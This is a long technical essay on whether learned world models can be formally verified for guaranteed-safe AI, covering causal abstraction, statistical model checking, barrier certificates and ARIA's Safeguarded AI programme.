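The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. A mapping learned for one price range also worked for another, with an IIA of 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the question barely affected the results.

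However, this high-level model is very small for verification. Its two yes-or-no variables have four possible combinations of values, and they describe a single decision rather than a state that changes over time.

### From average agreement to a sound abstraction

IIA is an average over sampled inputs, while a safety proof requires a bound that holds for every input at every step. Even rare mismatches add up over a long run. They may also become more common after the first step, because the world model's inputs are then its own predictions, which may differ from the data used to measure IIA.

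In another respect, causal abstraction is stricter than soundness. The algorithms in these studies are deterministic, so each high-level state has exactly one successor. The cart's 40-cell grid would not meet this requirement, because one cell can lead to several others. A sound abstraction only has to include the true successor, so an engineer can keep imperfect variables and add arrows to allow for their errors.

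Suppose alignment search finds a cart's position and velocity in two of a world model's 4,096 rotated latent coordinates, and an engineer divides those two into the usual 40 cells. For each cell and action, the engineer must compute a box that contains the next position and velocity for every latent vector in the cell, whatever the values of the other 4,094 coordinates. If those coordinates can shift the predicted position by at most 0.1 metres, widening each box by 0.1 metres on both sides covers the error. But if the shift can reach 5 metres, the engineer will be able to prove almost nothing with the abstraction, even if no shift that large appeared in the data.

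If this holds for every latent vector, it covers runs of any length, because each step starts from a state that the previous step covered. Checking it for the cart takes 120 queries to a network verifier, one for each pair of cell and action. The engineer also needs limits on the other coordinates that remain valid at every step, and a proof that the encoder puts each picture in the right cell. None of the studies described here attempts this for a learned world model.

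The theory allows for such a proof. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that abstract interpretation, an established way to prove properties of programs, is a special case of their framework. However, the required condition is hard to establish for every state of a large network.

Engineers could also train a network to match a chosen algorithm under interventions, instead of searching for a match after training. This might produce tighter bounds, as robust training did for the navigation controller, but they would still need the proof.

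### When the map does the work

Alignment search normally uses only rotations or other linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under a few assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the same task. Two of the assumptions are that the hidden state always contains enough information to identify the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some hidden state that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then decode the input, carry out the algorithm itself and return a hidden state that produces the required answer.

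They tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to work out who receives an object in a sentence with two names. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. Those models cannot have learned the algorithm, so the agreement must come from the map. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, that several different algorithms can align with the same network.

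The main reply is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map did badly on the test set. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar with an untrained network of Alpaca's size. Their best alignment reached an IIA of 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer, and fell to zero in every robustness check.

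Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to help with. They see this as a partial justification for linear maps, though they expect some networks to need more complicated ones.

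The objection matters less for a safety proof than for an explanation. A proof that a map gives a sound abstraction for every latent state is valid however contrived the map is. The objection still applies if the map has only been tested on samples, because a flexible map can fit the samples and fail elsewhere. A complicated map also makes the proof harder, because the verifier has to bound the map as well as the world model.

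The problem remains even if the search is restricted to linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the network. Suppose the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". A linear map can treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable. Copying this variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 2 along both directions. The value along the verb direction rises from −1 to 1, so the model predicts "are" instead of "is".

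Gender now appears to control the verb, although it does not affect it in ordinary runs. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in trained models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high IIA is necessary for a faithful variable but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

### World states inside sequence models

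Some networks seem to track a changing world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations with a non-linear probe, a small network trained for this purpose. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each piece by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of by color. Editing the encoded board changed the moves the model predicted, which is evidence that the model uses this encoding.

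Even with a perfect readout of the board, the model could have up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, states, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, black or white. As with object slots, the network supplies variables for a factored model but does not reduce the number of joint states.

A network that can't observe the full state has to track probabilities. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines how likely each symbol is. When there are three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered the intricate pattern that these points form.

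Beliefs are even harder to enumerate than states. The cart's abstraction has only 41 states, but an observer who is uncertain which one the cart is in could hold about 10 billion different beliefs, even if we round each probability to a multiple of 0.1.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent internal map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2024 with transformers trained on taxi routes in New York. The models nearly always predicted legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from these predictions, it contained streets that don't exist. The models also performed poorly when they had to handle detours.

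One of their tests uses a basic property of finite automata. Two routes that end at the same junction, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. If the model treats the two routes differently, one state per junction and destination is not enough to describe it. The real street map, though accurate for New York, would then be an unsound abstraction of the model because it would leave out some turns that the model can predict.

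### Programs extracted from recurrent networks

A small recurrent network is easier to turn into a finite model, because it reads one symbol at a time and updates a single hidden state. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings and merge those that the network treats alike. They extracted faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages, a benchmark of simple sets of binary strings. One of these languages contains every string without three zeros in a row. Its automaton needs only four states, three to count the zeros at the end of the string so far and one for strings that have already broken the rule.

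Extraction worked better when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed the network's internal states.

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, go further and produce programs. Their tool, MIPS, trains a recurrent network, simplifies it and extracts a finite-state machine whose update rules are lookup tables. It then searches for a formula that reproduces each table. For example, if a table returns 1 exactly when its two input bits differ, the formula is "exclusive or". MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

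A model checker can check a short program of this kind much more easily than it can check a network. But a proof about the program applies to the network only if the tables include every hidden state the network can reach, and the number of these states can double with every bit the network stores.

### Compact proofs

The compact proofs method uses an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is guaranteed to hold even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation only loosens the bound, so the bound's tightness also measures the explanation's quality.

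Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried using interpretability to verify transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of *K* numbers. Testing every input is feasible only for small *K*. With 64 possible numbers, there are 16.8 million inputs for *K* = 4, but more than 10¹⁸ for *K* = 10. If the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a verifier can check the attention and the copying separately instead of running every input.

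The researchers found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network gives shorter proofs, but they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying. Wilson Wu and colleagues later studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects, a task with only 14,400 inputs. Using their explanation of the networks, they proved that 45% of the trained networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time needed to test every input.

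These proofs are deterministic, but they are about an average. Like the average bounds for latent MDPs, they could miss errors in the rare states that lead to an accident.

Gross and colleagues identify compounding "structureless" errors as a key obstacle to larger proofs. An explanation captures the main pattern in the weights but leaves small residues with no known pattern, and a worst-case proof must assume they all push the output in the harmful direction. Suppose 1,000 residues each change an output by 0.01, up or down. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. If the correct answer leads the next best by 1, the network will almost always be right, yet the proof fails. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates for typical cases, which might scale to larger networks but would no longer provide a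 proof.

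## What do sampling and proof certificates offer when no finite abstraction can be built?

The heuristic estimates that Gross and colleagues suggest come without a guarantee. Statistical model checking doesn't cover every case either, but it bounds the error at a chosen confidence level. An engineer simulates the system many times, counts the accidents and computes a bound on their probability. A proof certificate also avoids listing states, but it keeps the worst-case guarantee. It is a single function of the state whose values show that no run can reach an accident.

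The number of runs needed for sampling doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows very large when accidents are rare. A proof certificate can establish that a system stays safe indefinitely. Tools have found and checked neural certificates for systems with up to nine variables in general benchmarks, and with up to 13,659 variables for monotone systems.

### Simulate, count, bound

Suppose a controller steers the cart on the ten-metre track for 100 seconds, and the cart leaves the track with an unknown probability *p*. In *k* independent runs, a share *p̂* ends in an accident. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often *p̂* is far from *p*. If *X* is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the average of exp(*t*(*X* − *p*)) is at most exp(*t*²/8) for any *t*. Multiplying this over *k* runs and applying Markov's inequality gives

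P(*p̂* − *p* ≥ *ε*) ≤ exp(*kt*²/8 − *ktε*).

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = 4*ε*, where it equals exp(−2*kε*²). The same limit holds for errors in the other direction, so the two together have a probability of at most 2 exp(−2*kε*²). To keep this below *δ*, the engineer needs

*k* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the number of runs is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles that number, while halving the error quadruples it.

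The formula doesn't contain the number of states, so if a world model takes a millisecond per step, 18,445 runs of 100 steps take 31 minutes whether the model has 41 states or DreamerV3's 10⁴⁸ discrete codes. The simulator only has to store the current state. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that statistical tools easily beat exhaustive ones in competitions that accept this kind of answer. It recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error and confidence.

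Many tools, however, report more confidence than their statistics justify. The textbook confidence interval for a proportion computes its width from the estimated proportion *p̂*, so after 688 runs without an accident it has zero width and implies that accidents are impossible. Another common mistake is to recompute the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, which lets a lucky streak end the test early. In Budde and colleagues' survey, only two of the ten tools that set the number of runs automatically used a sound method by default.

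Sampling can mislead more about averages than about probabilities. In one example, the whole expected reward comes from a path that the system takes about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 39% of the time, because the other sets of 500 runs missed the path. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the expected damage from rare accidents.

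### When accidents are rare

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs enough failure-free runs that a system with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)*ᵏ* ≤ 0.05, so *k* ≥ ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹.

At a tenth of a second per simulated run, three billion runs take nine and a half years on one processor, or three and a half days on a thousand. Three billion one-minute flights with a real drone would take 5,700 years. If one run fails during the test, the test needs about 4.7 billion runs in total.

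Importance splitting reduces the work by breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose the cart has to pass eight marks on the way to the end of the track, and one run in ten completes each of the nine stages. The simulator saves the states of the runs that reach the first mark, starts 10,000 new runs from those states, and repeats this at each later mark. Multiplying the shares of runs that complete each stage gives an estimate near 10⁻⁹ for the probability of reaching the end. If the saved states are representative, 90,000 short runs give a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Plain simulation would need more than 100 billion runs for the same standard error.

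The method requires a measure of how close the system is to an accident. Distance to the end of the track works for the cart, but there may be no known measure for a latent state with thousands of components. The method also fails if accidents happen suddenly, without passing through intermediate stages. It is useless in a deterministic model, because every copy of a saved state has the same future.

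### Starts, horizons and free choices

The result holds only for the distribution of starting states that the engineer sampled. If no start is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use can be up to ten times as high. If some real starts could never occur in the test, the test result puts no limit on the failure rate.

Each run must also end, but a cart that has stayed on the track for 100 seconds may leave it in the next second. To answer a question about unlimited time, the tool must detect when a run has entered a group of states it can never leave. Budde and colleagues note that this can require storing as many states as the whole model has, which removes sampling's memory advantage. Most benchmark models avoid this problem because each such group is a single state, but a learned model with continuous variables may have no single state that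 a run can never leave.

Free choices are even harder to handle by sampling. If a controller can pick any of three actions in each of the cart's 40 cells, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible controllers even without memory, too many to try them all. Picking every action at random, as Budde and colleagues do for the MDPs in their experiments, gives the accident probability of one random controller rather than the worst one.

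Scheduler sampling tries many controllers without storing any of them. Each controller is a single random number, which the tool combines with the current state to select an action, so a given controller always takes the same action in the same state. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) extends this technique to problems with several objectives. By Hoeffding's formula, testing 1,000 controllers to within 0.01, with 95% confidence in all the results together, takes 52,984 runs per controller, or about 53 million in total.

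The system can be at least as dangerous as the worst controller in the sample makes it, but a worse controller may exist. A sample of 3,000 random controllers will probably include a dangerous one if one in a thousand is dangerous. But if danger requires a particular choice in each of 20 states, only one controller in 3.5 billion makes all of them, and the sample will almost certainly miss it.

### Sampling with a trained network

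When a trained network chooses the actions, only one controller needs testing. Gros and colleagues developed deep statistical model checking, which treats the network as a black box and queries it for an action whenever the MDP has more than one available. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) describes their driving task, in which a vehicle must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The size of the network affects only the time per step, whereas several of the solver-based methods could not handle large networks.

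According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, the method still needs a formal, executable model of the task. The review also reports that researchers have used the method to improve policies and built it into MoGym, a toolbox for training and verifying agents.

Simulation can reveal faults that accuracy measures hide. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of Frozen Lake, a grid game with holes in the ice. A network that agrees with an expert in every state but one can still lead the player into a hole on most runs, if that state lies on the usual path. The paper's comparison uses up to 100 runs. With 100 runs, Hoeffding's formula allows an error of 0.14 in an estimated probability, which is precise enough to detect a bad policy but not to certify a good one.

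The simulator can also be a learned world model, as in the approximate shield for Atari agents, which samples futures from DreamerV2. The result then applies to the world model and not necessarily to the real system. If the model's predicted probabilities can be off by 10⁻⁶ at each step, its estimate of the probability of an accident within 100 steps can be off by 10⁻⁴. Even billions of simulated runs then can't support a claim that the real probability is below 10⁻⁹.

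### A function that separates safe from unsafe

A barrier function *B* assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves from *x* to *f*(*x*) in one step, it has to meet three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ *γ* for every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) ≥ *η* for every unsafe state.
- If *B*(*x*) ≤ *δ*, then *B*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *δ*.

The thresholds must satisfy *γ* ≤ *δ* < *η*. The certificate's value along a run then starts at or below *δ* and never rises above it, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

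The coasting cart's position plus twice its velocity, a sum that stays constant, is such a function. If the cart starts between 2 and 3 metres with a rightward speed of 0 to 2 metres per second, the sum starts at no more than 7, and it is above 10 beyond the right-hand end of the track.

Every safe deterministic system has a barrier function, such as the one that is 0 for every state the system can reach and 1 for all others. But this function may be as hard to write down as the reachable set, so researchers look for simpler ones. Samari and colleagues point out that the system may still be safe if they find none. A relaxed version, the *k*-inductive barrier, is easier to find because its value can rise temporarily, as long as it is back below its threshold within a fixed number of steps.

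With noise, the third condition applies to the expected value of *B*. If that value never rises and *B* is never negative, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most *γ*/*η*. For example, if *B* is at most 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, that probability is at most 1%. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists related functions for other requirements, such as reaching a goal or returning to a state infinitely often.

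The barrier function can itself be a neural network. Abate describes building it with the same loop of training and SMT solving that produces neural abstractions, except that the solver looks for states that violate the barrier conditions. The tool Fossil works this way. The solver needs a full description of the system's dynamics, although training needs only samples.

### Why the check is the bottleneck

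Verifying a neural control barrier function often takes more computation than training it. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) attribute the heavy computation in verification to both the size of the network and the number of state variables.

In continuous time, a verifier can check that *B* is falling wherever it equals the threshold. It bounds the network's slope and the system's motion over a small region, and splits the region if the bounds are too loose. The points where *B* equals the threshold form a surface, and splitting regions along it increases their number almost as fast as refining a whole grid. A certificate avoids storing a grid of states, but checking it can bring back the same exponential growth.

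Vertovec and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with linear bounds on the network and its slopes. This reduced the time to check one certificate with two hidden layers of 64 neurons from 635 seconds to 1.7 seconds, using 1,432 regions. Another network of the same size, for a different system, took 36 minutes and 3,026,098 regions. The method splits regions mostly where a condition is only just satisfied, so a certificate with a wider margin is easier to check. It also accepts a neural network as the system's dynamics, so it is one of the few methods described here that could apply directly to learned dynamics.

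*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents a method that can prove a certificate wrong as well as verify it. An earlier method verified five of seven certificates for a two-variable system and was inconclusive on the other two. The newer method can also be inconclusive for nonlinear systems.

Training and checking can also be combined. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on sets that cover all the relevant states instead of single points, so the certificate is valid as soon as the training loss reaches zero. The table shows average times over ten random starts for some of the paper's 13 benchmarks. PRoTECT searches for polynomial certificates using sum-of-squares optimisation.

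| System | Variables | Set-based training | Fossil | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% success | 67.8 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | not supported |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | not supported |

Set-based training took 17 times as long on the two-variable exponential system as on the nine-variable one, so the dynamics can matter more than the dimension. Fossil certified the nine-variable system in under two seconds, but in another test it found no certificate for a three-variable population model within 12 hours.

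Some methods avoid the exhaustive check by accepting a weaker guarantee. Abate cites work by Rickard and colleagues that uses the training samples to bound, with a stated confidence, how likely the certificate is to fail. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate while the system runs, and only in the region just ahead of its current state, which guarantees safety only for a short time.

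### Thousands of variables, with a condition

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reports the 12-hour failure from its tests. Its own method certified versions of the population model with up to 2,000 variables. The method works for monotone systems, in which increasing any variable or input can never decrease any variable at the next step. The unsafe states must also be those above some limit, such as a maximum number of cars on a stretch of road, so that increasing a variable never makes an unsafe state safe.

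For such systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone barrier function exists whenever the system is safe. This makes the check much cheaper. If a box of states has the upper corner *b*, every state *x* in the box satisfies

*B*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *B*(*f*(*b*)),

so a single simulator query at *b* can settle the third condition for the whole box. With 100 variables a box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but the other corners don't matter.

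| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Population model | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Traffic on a motorway | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

These are deterministic proofs from finitely many samples, and the tool doesn't use the system's equations. But an engineer has to know in advance that the system is monotone, because samples can't confirm it. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes stays fixed, which isn't always the case. A traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate was limited to one step ahead. The thousand-variable version avoided this by using up to 50,000 steps.

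The coasting cart is monotone, since a higher position or velocity never leads to a lower one. A controller that pushes the cart back towards the middle breaks this property, because a cart further to the right gets a stronger push to the left. Collisions don't fit the condition on unsafe states either, since moving one of two colliding cars further along the road can separate them. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But such an embedding typically tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable, and the gap between them can grow, as the boxes do in reachability analysis.

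A designer could make a learned dynamics model monotone by using only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. The model would then suit this method, but it would be accurate only if the real system is monotone too.

### What each route proves

The table compares the two methods with a sound finite abstraction.

| Method | What success proves | What it needs | Main cost |
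|---|---|---|---|
| Finite abstraction | Safety, or a bound on its probability, from every state in the approved cells | A bound on the next states for every cell | 10¹² cells for a twelve-variable drone at ten per axis |
| Statistical model checking | With stated confidence, the accident probability for one controller, one distribution of starts and a finite run | A simulator or the real system | 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01, three billion to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ |
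| Barrier certificate | Safety from every starting state for unlimited time, or a bound on the accident probability | Equations or bounds on the dynamics, or a known structure such as monotonicity | Finding a function and checking it over the whole state space |

Unlike abstractions and certificates, sampling can work directly on a physical system without assuming anything about its dynamics, as long as the runs are independent and represent real use. An abstraction or certificate for a learned model covers only the network.

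Sampling also makes images easier to handle, because it needs only a reliable way to tell whether a finished run contained an accident, such as checking the positions stored in a simulator. A certificate over a latent space needs a description of every unsafe latent state.

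## Could these methods reach the world models that guaranteed-safe AI calls for?

A proof about a learned model is useful only to the extent that the model is accurate, and guaranteed-safe AI needs accurate models of much more than carts and drones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee relative to a world model. Its examples include self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

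Existing methods could plausibly support a narrow version of guaranteed-safe AI, in which people or AI systems write the world model as equations or a program. These methods are far from producing a proof about the large simulators that companies train on video. AI systems that write proofs will probably help much more with the written models than with the trained simulators.

### What the three components have to do

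The world model has to predict how the AI system's output affects the world. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. It also has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which gives only a set of possibilities. An interval MDP contains both because it gives each probability as an interval.

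Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. This is sound but can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and a car needs 3 seconds to stop. In that time the pedestrian could move up to 6 metres in any direction, so the car could not pass an occupied pavement at normal speed.

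The specification can also increase the number of states. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example that limits to 10⁻⁴ the probability that someone is harmed who would not have been if the AI had done nothing. Checking this requires tracking two runs of the world model together, one with the AI and one without, under the same random events. A finite abstraction with *N* states then needs up to *N*² joint states. An engineer could avoid the joint states by limiting the probability of any harm, but the AI system would then fail the test because of accidents it did not cause.

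Dalrymple and colleagues list eleven levels for the verifier, from no guarantee (level 0) to a proof that people can read and check (level 10). They consider only the top three strong enough. Finite abstractions and barrier certificates can reach level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Statistical model checking seems closest to level 8, which requires a known limit on what a finite amount of testing has missed.

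The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that is proven safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

At one step per second, a year has 31.5 million steps, so keeping this probability at 99% requires an *ε* of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing that from observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of error-free operation, or nearly four months with a thousand copies of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's predictions at run time and switching to a trustworthy backup when they fail. That would relax the requirement, provided the monitor reacts before an accident.

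### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column below adds what a verifier would have to analyse at each level.

| Level | World model | What the verifier has to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Inputs and outputs, without their physical effects |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's neural network |
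| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Every causal model with enough probability to matter |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations or a program |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations or a program |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The AI system alone |

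Only level 1 inherently requires an abstraction of neural dynamics. At level 2, a network may propose the causal models and assign their probabilities, but the verifier can work directly with the causal models. Any learned parts in those models would still need their own bounds.

At levels 2 to 4, the task resembles one that reachability tools already attempt, which is to verify a neural controller acting in a system with explicit dynamics. The largest system for which they have proved correct behaviour has twelve state variables. Writing the model as a program makes its structure visible, but a program with many interacting variables has as many joint states as a network that tracks the same variables.

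Dalrymple and colleagues place world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, since few such models come with a proof from the laws of physics. They also accept that writing a model entirely by hand may be impossible for complex systems such as the world economy. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Learning a distribution over theories from data by approximate Bayesian inference would usually reach level 2.

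### The size of current simulators

The best-known learned world models are at level 1. According to Google DeepMind's August 2025 announcement, Genie 3 generates an interactive scene from a text description at 24 frames per second and 720p, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. A 720p colour frame contains 2.76 million numbers, 900 times as many as the largest images in Cai and colleagues' braking proofs. Three minutes of video is 4,320 frames, while the longest ARCH-COMP benchmark has 500 control steps.

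Genie 3's next frame can depend on what a place looked like about a minute earlier, so the model's state includes much more than the current frame. A sound abstraction would have to cover all the earlier information the model can use.

Google DeepMind did not say how many parameters Genie 3 has when it announced the model, but the first Genie, from 2024, had 11 billion. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, has 1.2 billion and predicts in a latent space instead of generating pixels. World models released since then may well be larger. The controller in the twelve-variable quadrotor proof has about 9,000 parameters.

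The number of pixels overstates the difficulty if the scenes have a low intrinsic dimension. But a simulator that can generate almost any scene from a description has no small, fixed set of coordinates. An engineer could restrict it to one warehouse with one robot and look for a few coordinates there, but would still need a bound on how the rest of the latent state affects those coordinates.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

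The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, the programme most directly aimed at this goal. Dalrymple's original plan for the programme described a "gatekeeper" built from frontier AI models. The models would help experts write a mathematical world model and a specification, train a controller that is easy to verify, and search for a proof. A small, formally verified checker would then decide whether the controller could run. Possible demonstrations included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating mobile phone channels.

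Dalrymple wanted a modelling language whose state spaces need not be finite, or even finite-dimensional. A proof would divide such a space into finitely many cases and use a certificate, such as a barrier function, within each, rather than rely on a fine grid. The cases can be large because the certificate covers the continuous motion inside them, so their number need not grow with the accuracy of the model. This approach still requires finding the cases and the certificates.

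Composition is central to the plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann proposes a common language that engineers could use to combine differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model. It would be based on category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page listed 22 theory projects in August 2026, 15 of them still active. The leaders of two of these projects wrote the paper on assume-guarantee reasoning for Lyapunov functions.

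The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped the machine-learning strand, for which ARIA had earmarked £18 million, because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and he thought they would soon have many of the required capabilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It said it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available.

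ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In November 2026 it was still accepting proposals for more. Earlier projects on physical applications, including one that has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, can run to their scheduled end. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

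Cybersecurity suits formal proof because software is unusually easy to model. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made purely by sending data have a bounded surface that engineers can in principle describe completely. Cybersecurity may be the best use of the money, but success there would provide little evidence about learned models of physical systems.

### Can anyone build an adequate model?

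Andrew Dickson doubts that these methods could reach such models. In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), he argues that a proof is about symbols in a model, and that we can expect only rough approximations of complicated physical systems. Even if we knew the physical laws perfectly, he says, we would need data about the system's initial state that nobody can collect. His objection is strongest for systems like the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that predicting whether a molecule is toxic requires facts about human cells as well as physics.

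The first of their three replies to the general claim that the world is too complex is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. This is right, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. In the example of the camera and the cart, a dynamics error of half a metre left no room for perception error.

Their second reply is that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible, but I don't think that conclusion follows.

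A planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way. This is how people cross crowded stations without being able to predict where everyone else will walk. A safety proof, by contrast, has to cover every way that things could go wrong.

The third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because regulators can then challenge the assumptions. But a test on the physical system doesn't need a model of its physics, so the two approaches can fail for different reasons.

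The case for proofs is stronger in narrow domains, where the model has to include only what the specification mentions. Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places. The practical question for each application is then whether the model is broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

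Others would accept probabilistic estimates. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges to the right answer with more computation, and Yoshua Bengio has proposed using neural networks to approximate a distribution over theories in this way. Such methods could handle larger models, but knowing that an estimate will converge doesn't show how wrong it is today. Suppose harm is certain under a theory that has a probability of one in a thousand. A sample of 100 theories would miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimated risk could then be close to zero.

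### What AI-written proofs change

Formal proofs used to require a lot of expert labour. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years. In a recent benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean.

AI systems have also begun to prove new mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented arguments, generated by a version of its model Astra, for problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs have no unproved steps. In an announcement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions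 cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model failed to solve.

A small program can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. Using AI to find proofs could therefore remove much of the labour that has limited verification. The coasting cart needed only two abstract states once someone noticed that its position plus twice its velocity never changes. An AI system could search for such quantities, as well as for barrier functions, the statements used in predicate abstraction, and the assumptions that connect separately verified components.

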